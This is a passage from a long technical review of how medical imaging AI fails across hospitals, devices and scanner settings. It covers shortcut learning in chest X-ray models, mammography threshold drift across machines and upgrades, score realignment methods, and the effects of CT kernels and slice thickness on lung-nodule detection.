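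Zech and colleagues then tested whether networks would use the hospital as a shortcut. They assembled five data sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every data set 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split between the hospitals varied. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is better evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary external validation, where patients, labels and equipment all change at once.

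The Indiana figures are imprecise because the collection included only 39 cases of pneumonia. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals had the best AUC in Indiana, at 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the network trained on Mount Sinai alone and 0.725 for NIH alone. Pooling data from several hospitals may therefore still help, even when it creates a shortcut, but the AUC elsewhere is likely to be well below the pooled 0.931.

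### COVID-19 and the left-right marker

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of patients with COVID-19, so many of them took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation with 408 positive X-rays, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. (DeGrave and colleagues published the final version in 2021.)

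They also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from one region. These networks did just as poorly on outside images. The negative X-rays came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

To check whether the networks were using a shortcut, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of them had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds. Tests like these show directly that a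 model uses a particular feature, but someone has to suspect that feature first.

External validation can miss shortcuts that also exist at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body, about as well in images from new sources as in images from the training sources. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and still pass external validation. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network may learn to detect drains. It could do well at any hospital where many of the patients have already been treated, and then fail in an emergency department, where they haven't.

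These COVID-19 models probably did little harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals mostly relied on laboratory tests.

### Seven networks and four public collections

Later network designs have not solved the problem. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven kinds of network on each of four large public collections and tested each network on all four: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from NIH and PadChest from Spain. The networks had to identify five conditions, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, as well as X-rays with no abnormality. The table gives the AUC for each pair of training and test collections, averaged over the seven networks.

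| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The average AUC was 0.88 when the training and test images came from the same collection and 0.63 when they didn't. Rafferty and Rajan used only X-rays in which the beam had passed from back to front, so differences in beam direction can't explain the drop.

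Fixed thresholds made performance on other collections worse. The researchers set each network's thresholds on its own collection and left them unchanged for the others, as a hospital might when it installs finished software. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average specificity of 0.755 there. On MIMIC-CXR its specificity was 0.001 and its sensitivity 0.999, so it flagged almost every patient for almost every condition. Its AUC there was 0.66, so it could still rank patients somewhat better than chance, but its flags gave almost no information about who was ill.

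Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance depends more on the pair of collections than on the type of network. The averages support this, but individual networks could differ widely. Two closely related networks trained on CheXpert had almost the same AUC there, 0.83 and 0.82, yet one scored 0.59 on PadChest and the other 0.88. The researchers trained each network only once per collection, so some of this difference may be due to chance. The PadChest averages are also unreliable because they include pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), for which there were only 48 PadChest images, about five of them in the test set.

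The labels are another source of uncertainty. Two radiologists each checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. But different labelling rules can't be the main reason for every drop in the table, because networks trained on MIMIC-CXR did barely better than chance on CheXpert even though the same software labelled both collections. The patients may have differed, since MIMIC-CXR includes many people in intensive care.

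### When a site signature becomes a shortcut

Rafferty and Rajan also ran a source-prediction test. A developer takes images from several sites, replaces the diagnoses with the names of the sites, and trains a network to predict where each image came from. If it does much better than chance on new patients, the images contain a site signature, which is a trace, unrelated to disease, of the site or device that produced them. With four collections of equal size, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network correctly identified at least 99.9% of the images from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and 90% of those from CheXpert. (Tissue slides carry similar signatures of the centres that prepared them.)

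Some of the network's success may come from differences between the patients rather than the equipment. X-rays contain clues to a person's age, and 63% of patients in the PadChest images were over 65, compared with 12% in ChestX-ray14. Age alone could not produce nearly perfect results, but it could make a weaker equipment signature look stronger than it is. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing patients of similar age, sex and health.

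A site signature gives a disease model a possible shortcut, but the model may not use it. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined separately whether such a shortcut was available and whether a disease model used it. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue produces as it absorbs the light. The study used calf images from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. A German hospital had taken all the images with two devices of the same model.

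Broken sensors and electrical noise left streaks and rings in the images, in patterns that differed between devices. Bender and colleagues corrected these faults as well as they could, but a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC was 0.98 when the network was given only a patch of tissue 3 mm square, about 1% of the original image.

They then trained networks to detect the disease on selections of patients in which device and disease were correlated to different degrees. In one selection, the correlation was 0.5. If half the people are ill and each device scans half the people, then 75% of those scanned on one device are ill, compared with 25% on the other. The network trained on this selection did well on test sets with the same correlation, but its AUC fell steadily as the researchers weakened the correlation and then reversed it. The network tended to classify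 people scanned on the first device as ill and those scanned on the second as healthy.

When the researchers removed the link between device and disease from the training data, the network performed about equally well on both devices, whatever the mix in the test set. The device signature was still in the images, and the network's early layers still encoded it, but it no longer helped to predict the disease. Bender and colleagues call these two properties "detectability" and "utility". The source-prediction test measures only detectability. To estimate utility, developers need to compare disease rates across the devices in their training data, which requires only a simple table.

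Bender and colleagues found bias even at a weak correlation of 0.25 between device and disease, equivalent to disease rates of about 62% on one device and 38% on the other. They suggest this was partly because the disease was much harder to recognise than the device, with an AUC of about 0.77 against 1.0. The same reasoning may explain the hip fracture results. In New York, the scanner was easy to recognise and the fractures were hard to see, while in Adelaide the cropped, detailed images made the fractures much easier to find.

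The photoacoustic study is small, and its two devices were different versions of the same model, so two identical machines might leave less distinct signatures. To balance the training data, the researchers also had to leave out some patients, and they had few to begin with.

Using only one machine doesn't remove the risk either, because sensors wear out and technicians replace parts and update software. If researchers scan all the healthy volunteers in the spring and all the patients in the autumn, and a sensor breaks over the summer, a classifier can use the effects of the fault on the images as a shortcut to tell the two groups apart.

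## Breast-screening software on different mammography machines

Software that has learned to recognise disease without relying on shortcuts can still make errors if a new machine shifts the software's scores, as at the invented hospital B. Breast-screening software scores each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) and compares the score with a fixed threshold chosen using older images.

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, a further review determines whether the woman is recalled for more tests. Software can replace one of the readers, assist them, or sort the mammograms beforehand.

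Mammography machines differ in their software as well as their hardware. Before a radiologist sees an image, the machine reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI companies design their products for these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. When a manufacturer adjusts the processing to suit the human eye, it therefore also changes the images that the screening software receives.

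### One threshold for three machines

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial product ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The women were 50 to 69 years old and attended one of six sites in 2022 or 2023. Radiologists had found 115 cancers at screening. Another 15 were interval cancers, diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that had seemed clear.

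The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers set the threshold at the score with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For all the mammograms together, that score was 23. They then repeated the calculation for each machine.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers, including interval cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
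| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| **Shared threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| **Machine's own threshold** | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

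Scores on the Philips machine were much lower, both for healthy women and for women with cancer. Differences between the women do not seem to explain this. After Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether it was a woman's first screening, the average score was 6.4 on Philips, 15.8 on GE and 16.6 on Siemens.

### The Philips figures step by step

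Of the 5,764 women screened on the Philips machine, 35 had cancer. At a threshold of 23, the software flags about 288 women, including 23 with cancer and about 265 false alarms. It misses 12 of the 33 cancers that the radiologists found but flags both of the interval cancers, which the radiologists missed.

Lowering the threshold to 16 raises the number of women flagged to about 484, including 27 with cancer. The programme would find four more cancers but also produce about 190 more false alarms, or roughly 48 for each additional cancer. The software would still miss 8 of the 33 cancers that the radiologists found.

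On the Siemens machine, the threshold rises from 23 to 37, which removes about 1,250 flags but misses two more cancers. On the GE machine, it rises to 30, which removes about 280 flags and misses no more cancers. Across all three machines, the share of women flagged falls from 18.6% to 12.7%, while the number of cancers flagged rises from 109 to 111. Separate thresholds therefore help mostly by reducing false alarms on the Siemens machine, and they only slightly increase the number of cancers found on the Philips machine.

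The Youden index also affects the result because it gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same value as one point of specificity. Among women screened on the Philips machine, the healthy outnumber those with cancer by 164 to 1, so the index weights one missed cancer the same as 164 false alarms. A programme that considered a missed cancer worse than that would choose a threshold below 16.

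### How far the Swiss results can be trusted

The difference in scores is well established because it is based on thousands of mammograms per machine. The sensitivity on Philips is much less certain because it is based on 35 cancers, so each cancer detected or missed changes it by almost three percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval is 48% to 81% at the shared threshold and 60% to 90% at the machine's own threshold.

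Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. A threshold that works best on one set of 35 cancers partly reflects chance, so it will probably do somewhat worse on another set. There were too few cancers to set some aside for testing.

They conclude that performance on the Philips machine remained poor even with its own threshold. The software clearly gives low scores to Philips images, but the evidence that it is worse at telling healthy women from women with cancer on that machine is weaker. With a separate threshold for each machine, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips, 86.8% on GE and 87.7% on Siemens, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Sensitivity was lowest on Philips partly because the threshold selected there using the Youden index happened to flag few women. Flagging 12.9% of them, as on Siemens,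 would have caught at least as many cancers and perhaps more.

The radiologists' sensitivity on Philips machines was 94.3%, but this comparison favours them because a cancer they missed counts against them only if doctors diagnosed it within a year. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Swedish data, radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with one year of follow-up and 54% with three.

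The Swiss study also simulated the software as the only reader, so that every flag led to a recall. Using it this way would not be legal, and iCAD, which makes the software, intends it as an aid to radiologists. The radiologists could still have found a cancer that scored low on a Philips image, but the low score might have made them less suspicious. Radiologists in the programme read images from several machines. A score of 20 is among the highest 8% on Philips machines, but about a quarter of all mammograms on Siemens machines score higher. The radiologists and the people running the programme did not know about this difference at first, and the software's licence covered all three machines.

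Blum and colleagues suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that the training set contained about six million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Other explanations include image processing, radiation dose and how staff position the breast. Each site used only one machine at a time, so differences between sites could also contribute.

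### Other software, opposite results

Schurz and colleagues tested three AI systems on mammograms from Philips and GE machines in three Swedish regions. All three systems had a higher AUC on the Philips images, so Philips images are not inherently difficult for software.

They then chose a threshold on one brand's images and applied it to the other's. Thresholds chosen on GE images were too low for Philips images and increased false positives by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Thresholds chosen on Philips images were too high for GE images and reduced the number of cancers detected by 13% to 33%.

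In Switzerland, the Philips machine needed a lower threshold than the GE machine, while in Sweden it needed a higher one. The right threshold depends on the combination of machine and software, so a screening programme can't use a general correction for Philips machines.

Choosing a threshold on an unrepresentative group of women also caused errors, but smaller ones. False positives rose by up to 232% when Schurz and colleagues chose the threshold using only women in their forties, and by up to 80% when they used only women with dense breasts. The systems also performed differently in two regions that both used GE machines, so brand doesn't fully explain the differences. The researchers suspect that machine models and software versions also contribute.

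Differences between machines can also distort a threshold when the data come from the hospitals that will use the software. Cancers are rare, so researchers often collect cases over many years and add healthy women separately. When Schurz and colleagues used data on healthy women from early years and cancers from later ones, the resulting thresholds increased false positives by 87% to 130%, mainly because hospitals had changed their machines and software in between.

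### A newer model from the same manufacturer

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). They first ran it on past mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016, from 115,973 women at five screening services. It performed similarly on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. But it would have recalled 10.9% of women screened on Hologic's newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those screened on its older Lorad Selenia.

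Comparing brands could not have revealed this. Only 4,692 women had mammograms on the newer model, compared with 77,840 on the older one, so the recall rate for all Hologic machines together was about 6.6%.

The researchers then connected the system to two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. It scored new mammograms as they arrived, but the results did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set each service's threshold using historical data, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's.

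After about two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the thresholds, and recall fell to 6.7% at the first service, which met the target, and to 10% at the second, still more than five points above the human rate. The AUC was 0.98 both in the historical data and in live use.

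### Why the ranking survived

Most women who attend screening are healthy, and the threshold falls within the upper end of their scores, so a small rise in scores can push many of them over it. If healthy women's scores follow a bell curve, raising every score by 0.3 standard deviations would increase the share who reach the threshold from 6.3% to 10.9%, which are the recall rates on the older and newer Hologic models.

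If the scores of women with cancer rise by the same amount as those of healthy women, the AUC does not change, as with the invented hospitals A and B. If only the healthy women's scores rose, the AUC would fall slightly, from 0.98 to about 0.97 if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The live study had only 73 cancers, too few to detect such a small drop reliably.

*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (2023) reports that, with a threshold of 10, the software's sensitivity was 90.1% on Siemens machines and 81.8% on another manufacturer's. Its specificity was 86.4% and 89.7%, respectively. The AUC was 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on the others.

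### Why machines may not explain the whole shift

If the earlier difference held, replacing every Lorad Selenia with a Selenia Dimensions would raise recall from 6.3% to 10.9%. This is close to the 11.3% and 12.3% in London, so new machines may well have been the main cause of the higher recall there. But about eight years separated the data used to set the thresholds from the live test, and other things changed too.

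Kelly and colleagues point out that the human readers had become more specific, especially at the second service. This lowered the target, which depended on the human recall rate, but could not have raised the software's scores. The mix of women also changed, with cancer more common after the threshold change than before it. Recall rates varied considerably from week to week.

The data do not quite support the researchers' statement, in their discussion, that changes in machine type doubled the recall rate. The direct comparison of the two Hologic models shows an increase of about 70%, and the women screened on each may have differed. The larger increase in London coincided with all the other changes.

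### An upgrade that tripled recalls

An evaluation in north-east Scotland provides better evidence that a machine can cause such a shift. Researchers ran Kheiron's Mia software on past mammograms from 55,916 women. The region's five machines were all Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older model, the Lorad Selenia, but had not evaluated it on the Dimensions. Mia's AUC was 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% recalled by human readers.

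Kheiron calculated a new threshold from local data, but partway through the records Mia's monthly recall rate then jumped from between 8% and 13% of women to between 24% and 39%. Mia had not changed. The jump coincided with an upgrade to the mammography machines' own software, which the service had installed on four machines at different times.

The jump followed each machine's upgrade, and the upgrades happened on different dates, so a change in the women is unlikely to have caused it. The first human reader's sensitivity and specificity barely changed. Kheiron then set separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade. On mammograms it had not used to set these thresholds, the recall rate was 13.0% and Mia flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening.

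When the same service tested a later version of Mia on new patients in 2023, it stopped all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines during the test. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that Mia nevertheless recalled 14.6% of women, up from 13.0%. They suggest that chance or a software change before the study began may explain the increase. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating Mia first, but the service did not have time to recalibrate it and get the approvals.

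The study still went well because people checked the flags. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had not recalled. Senior readers looked at these mammograms again, most of them for less than 30 seconds, and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. When people review every flag, a threshold that is somewhat too low mainly adds to their work, but one that is too high is harder to notice because nobody looks again at the cancers that the software fails to flag.

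Few programmes can stop all upgrades for long. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 UK mammography machines in 2023 and early 2024. There were seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. One screening unit had image processing settings that no other Siemens machine in the audit shared. The researchers did not test whether these differences affect AI scores, but they warn that a hospital sometimes cannot reverse an upgrade that turns out to cause problems. (They identify the Scottish upgrade as version 1.10 of the Hologic software, whereas the original evaluation recorded a change from 1.7 to 1.8, so it is unclear which changes to the images were responsible.)

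### Realigning scores without new diagnoses

To set a new threshold in the usual way, a hospital needs images from the new machine, along with the diagnoses of the women screened. At the Swiss rate of about six cancers per 1,000 women, it would have to screen more than 17,000 women to collect 100 cancers, and then wait for interval cancers to appear.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, describe a method that needs no diagnoses. The team, which included researchers from Kheiron, calls it unsupervised prediction alignment. It has three steps:

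1. Collect the software's scores for a reference set of images from the old machine and for a set from the new one, and work out what share of each set falls at or below each score.
2. Match the scores that have the same rank in both sets, and draw straight lines between the matched points.
3. Use those lines to convert every later score from the new machine.

The Swiss scores can show how this works, with Siemens as the reference. A quarter of Siemens mammograms scored 4 or less, half scored 10 or less, and three quarters scored 21 or less. The corresponding Philips scores were 2, 3 and 6. A Philips score of 3 therefore becomes 10, and a 6 becomes 21. A 5 is two thirds of the way from 3 to 6, so it becomes about 17. (The real method uses many more points than three.)

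A threshold of 23 would then flag about 23.5% of the Philips mammograms, the same as on Siemens. The software would find more cancers, but false alarms on Philips would rise from about 265 to more than 1,300. Realignment copies the behaviour of the reference machine, so the threshold must already work well on that machine.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a cancer detection network and set its threshold on 3,221 women screened on Hologic machines, so that sensitivity equalled specificity. They then tested it on three other brands. Realignment raised the Youden index from 0.295 to 0.651 on IMS Giotto machines, but lowered it slightly on Siemens machines, from 0.599 to 0.594, and on GE machines, from 0.644 to 0.640.

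The method also largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on Siemens and GE machines. The Youden index, which depends on the sum of the two, did not improve because the gain in one roughly equalled the loss in the other. The balance would still matter in a programme that needs high sensitivity.

Scores from about 250 women screened on the new machine were enough for good results, and many screening sites see 500 women within days. The researchers also simulated one hospital phasing in a new scanner and another installing an upgrade, which they imitated by sharpening the images. Every week, they recalculated the conversion for each machine using its previous two weeks of scores. This kept sensitivity and specificity balanced while the new scanner was phased in. After an upgrade, the correction lags because the first week's conversion still relies on scores from before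 the change.

Changing the threshold for each machine would be simpler, but realignment makes a score mean roughly the same thing on every machine. Radiologists like those in St. Gallen would then not have to remember which machine produced each image. In one test, realignment reduced the average calibration error on a new scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the reference machine's 0.13.

### When realignment hides a real change

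Realignment assumes that cancer is about equally common among the women screened on each machine. If cancer is more common among the women on one machine, more of them will have high scores for that reason, and realignment will wrongly lower those scores.

Suppose the software flags 90% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women at a screening unit, 10 of whom have cancer, it flags 9 with cancer and 99 without. The hospital then installs the software in a clinic for women with symptoms, where 100 in every 1,000 have cancer. The clinic's machine produces identical images, so no correction is necessary, and for every 1,000 women the software should flag 90 with cancer and 90 without.

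Realignment would bring the total number of women flagged back down to 108, so the share flagged would look normal. But if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the software would then flag only 77 of the 100 women with cancer, missing 23 instead of 10.

If the hospital knows how common cancer is in the new group, it can avoid this by adjusting the reference set to match. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic realignment when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that someone can investigate.

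Realignment also can't help if the software has become worse at ranking women on the new machine. Realignment changes the scores but keeps their order, so the AUC on that machine stays the same. If the software really distinguishes cancers less well on the Swiss Philips machine, the only remedies are to retrain it or stop using it there.

A later method tries to determine whether the machine or the patients have changed, again without diagnoses. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compare the scores and general features of new images with those of a reference set, using a separate network to extract the features. If either has shifted, they use the scores to estimate how common each diagnosis now is, and resample the reference set to match. If the image features no longer differ, the shift is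 explained by a change in how common each diagnosis is. If they still differ, the images have changed in some other way, for example because of a new scanner or a different group of patients.

With 250 mammography examinations, a test that used only the scores detected 25% of the scanner changes, while tests that used image features from trained networks detected at least 80%. However, the software in this experiment classified breast density, and every density category is far more common than cancer. At the Swiss rate, 250 examinations would include only one or two cancers, so even a doubling of the cancer rate would be indistinguishable from chance.

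## CT and MRI: scanner settings that change what the software sees

A mammography machine produces much the same kind of image until someone upgrades or replaces it. With CT and MRI, staff choose settings for each examination, so two patients can get very different images from the same scanner on the same day.

### What the settings do to a CT image

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer reconstructs cross-sections, or slices, from the measurements. Each point in a slice has a density on the Hounsfield scale, which puts air at −1,000 and water at 0.

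Projecting the measurements straight back into an image would give a blur, so the computer first applies a filter, which radiologists call the reconstruction kernel. A soft kernel suppresses fine detail, leaving the image smooth but slightly blurred. A sharp kernel boosts fine detail, which makes edges crisp but also increases random grain, or noise. The computer can apply either kernel to the same raw measurements.

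The radiation dose determines how much noise there is to begin with. X-ray photons reach the detector at random, and the relative error in counting them is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Halving the dose therefore raises the noise by about 41%.

Slice thickness determines how much tissue the computer averages into each point. Suppose a lung nodule (a small round growth) is 4 mm across and as dense as water, which is 0 on the CT scale, and the lung tissue around it is −850. In 1 mm slices, the centre of the nodule reads 0. A 5 mm slice centred on the nodule contains 4 mm of nodule and 1 mm of lung at that point, so it reads −170. If the nodule lies evenly across the boundary between two 5 mm slices, each contains 2 mm of nodule and 3 mm of lung, and both read −510.

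### Why MRI values have no fixed unit

MRI has no equivalent of the Hounsfield scale. The scanner uses radio pulses to disturb hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field and records the signal they emit as they recover. In a basic scan, the brightness of a tissue is roughly

brightness = M × (1 − e^(−TR/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2)

T1 and T2 are recovery times that depend on the tissue. TR, the time between pulses, and TE, the delay before the scanner records the signal, are scanner settings. M depends on the amount of hydrogen in the tissue, but also on the receiving antenna (the coil) and the amplifier, so the same brain might read 400 on one machine and 800 on another.

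Developers usually rescale each image to a standard mean and spread, which would remove a simple doubling but can't undo a change in timing. For example, the brain's white matter has a T1 of roughly 600 milliseconds and a T2 of roughly 80, while its grey matter has a T1 of roughly 950 and a T2 of roughly 100. If M is 1,000 for both, white matter is brighter with a TR of 500 and a TE of 15, at 469 against 352. With a TR of 4,000 and a TE of 100, grey matter is brighter, at 362 against 286. Radiologists treat these as two different types of image, and developers wouldn't confuse them. But hospitals also choose slightly different timings for the same type of image, which changes the contrast between tissues by smaller amounts.

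### Keeping the patient the same

Comparing one hospital's patients with another's can't show how much of a difference in performance comes from the scanner. In the brain tumour data from *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer* (2025), one site had scanned all 530 patients on Siemens machines, and another had scanned all 374 on GE machines. If a model did worse at the second site, no statistical adjustment could separate the effect of the machines from that of the patients or the staff.

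One solution is to scan the same person on several machines. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, used brain scans of volunteers who had travelled between sites. A classifier identified the site with an accuracy of 0.79, and differences between groups of patients are an unlikely explanation when the same people visited each site. (Harmonisation, which adjusts images to reduce such differences, lowered the accuracy to 0.42.)

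Patients can change between scans, and each extra CT scan exposes them to radiation. Staff can avoid both problems by scanning a phantom, an object of known size and composition, instead of a patient, but phantoms lack the variety of real bodies and diseases.

The other solution is to scan a patient once and reconstruct the raw data in several ways, so that the patient, dose and positioning are the same in every image. This method can test only the effects of choices made after the scan, such as the reconstruction kernel, and it requires raw data, which hospitals often delete.

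*How scan parameter choice affects deep learning-based coronary artery disease assessment* summarises two early studies of software that detects nodules. In a phantom study, changing the X-ray tube's voltage or the reconstruction method only slightly affected how well the software detected nodules. In the other study, a team reconstructed raw data from 24 patients in 16 ways and found that the kernel, noise reduction and reconstruction method all affected the sensitivity of a commercial nodule detector.

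### One scan, two kernels

*Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) describes a larger experiment of this kind. It used chest scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a US study. Each scan was reconstructed twice from the same raw data, once with a soft Siemens kernel and once with a sharp one. Soliman ran both versions through a publicly available neural network that draws a box around each suspected nodule and gives it a confidence score.

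The network found 155 nodules in both versions. Their measured diameters differed by 0.27 mm on average, and neither version always gave the larger one. Such a small difference matters only near a cut-off. The Fleischner guidelines, which radiologists use to decide how to follow up a nodule, have cut-offs at 6 and 8 mm. A nodule that measures 5.8 mm with one kernel and 6.3 mm with the other would change category, and the patient might get different advice about another scan. Of the 155 nodules, 8 (5.2%) changed category.

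Soliman then examined 367 nodules from 110 patients, counting a change of category only if the diameter had shifted by more than 0.41 mm, the usual variation between repeat scans. The category changed for 5.9% of nodules of 3 to 6 mm, 12% of those of 6 to 10 mm (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), and none above 10 mm. The average shift of 0.27 mm is smaller than the variation between repeat scans, so for most nodules the kernel adds little to the existing uncertainty.

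The confidence scores hardly differed between the two kernels, and Soliman concludes that the kernel affects measurement but not detection. The claim about detection is weaker than the one about measurement, because the comparison included only nodules that the network found with both kernels and so excluded any that it missed with one of them.

Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, avoided this problem by asking radiologists to find the nodules. They ran a commercial product on screening scans from 300 people in Tianjin, China, reconstructed with different kernels. Two radiologists agreed on which nodule, if any, should determine each person's follow-up, and 111 people had such a nodule. The software detected 97 of these nodules with a medium-soft kernel and 91 with a sharp kernel, a difference that could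 easily be due to chance.

The kernel had a much larger effect on how the software classified the nodules it found. When the largest nodule it reported was also the one the radiologists had chosen, the software agreed with them on the nodule's type in 50 of 57 cases with the medium-soft kernel, but in only 11 of 62 with the sharp kernel. In one published example, it labelled a solid nodule as calcified, possibly because sharp kernels can exaggerate density at edges. Calcium often means that a nodule is harmless, and the study's rules excluded calcified nodules when selecting the one that mattered most. As a result, the software reported a nodule that needed attention in only 35 of the 111 people who had one when it used the sharp kernel, compared with 86 with the medium-soft kernel. A hospital that tested only whether the software could find nodules would have missed almost all of this problem.

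(Coreline Soft, which makes the product, is among the researchers' affiliations, though the result is hardly flattering to it.)

### Simulating a lower dose

Researchers can change the kernel after a scan, but actually changing the dose requires a second exposure to radiation. Soliman therefore simulated lower doses by adding noise to existing scans from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CTs. Soliman also simulated other kernels and thicker slices, changing one setting at a time in about 180 cases.

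Added noise lowered the network's confidence, especially for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect their measured size. The simulated kernel changed the measured size but not the confidence. Soliman takes this as evidence that noise and sharpness cause separate kinds of error. If so, a hospital could predict what a given change of settings would do.

Real kernels do not separate the two so clearly. In the paired scans, switching from the soft kernel to the sharp one raised the fine-grained noise about fivefold. The confidence scores hardly changed, though they should have dropped if noise of any kind lowered confidence. Perhaps the simulated noise differed from the real noise in a way that changed the network's output, or perhaps the most affected nodules were among those left out of the comparison.

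The simulated kernel change also differed from the real one in the size of its effects. It shifted diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real change, but altered the fine texture of the image only about one-eighth as much. A developer who relied on the simulation would overestimate the errors in diameter and underestimate the change in texture, and no single correction factor could correct both.

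Lower confidence can be an early sign of missed nodules, but a nodule whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 still counts as detected if the threshold is 0.5. Misses remained rare in these simulations, but most of the nodules were solid, with few of the fainter, partly transparent ones that Soliman expects to be more vulnerable. All the results come from one network.

### Thick slices and small nodules

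Slice thickness had a clearer effect on detection. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an earlier study of the same network, Soliman found that simulated dose reductions lowered sensitivity by about 4 percentage points, while 5 mm slices lowered it by 19.

Soliman (2026), in *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, reanalysed those results using only the 408 nodules that all four of the collection's radiologists had marked. The network found 84.8% of them at 1 mm, 82.4% at 3 mm and 71.6% at 5 mm. The small change between 1 mm and 3 mm is consistent with Mao and colleagues' finding of no clear difference between 1 mm and 2 mm.

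Averaging should affect small nodules most. The invented 4 mm nodule measured −510 when it lay across two thick slices. The software that Mao and colleagues tested counts tissue as part of a solid nodule only above −450, so it would not count even the centre of this one. In Soliman's data, sensitivity was 92.4% when the distance between slices was less than half the nodule's diameter, and 61.4% when it was at least the full diameter. But part of that gap is probably due to size alone, since small nodules are harder to find at any slice thickness.

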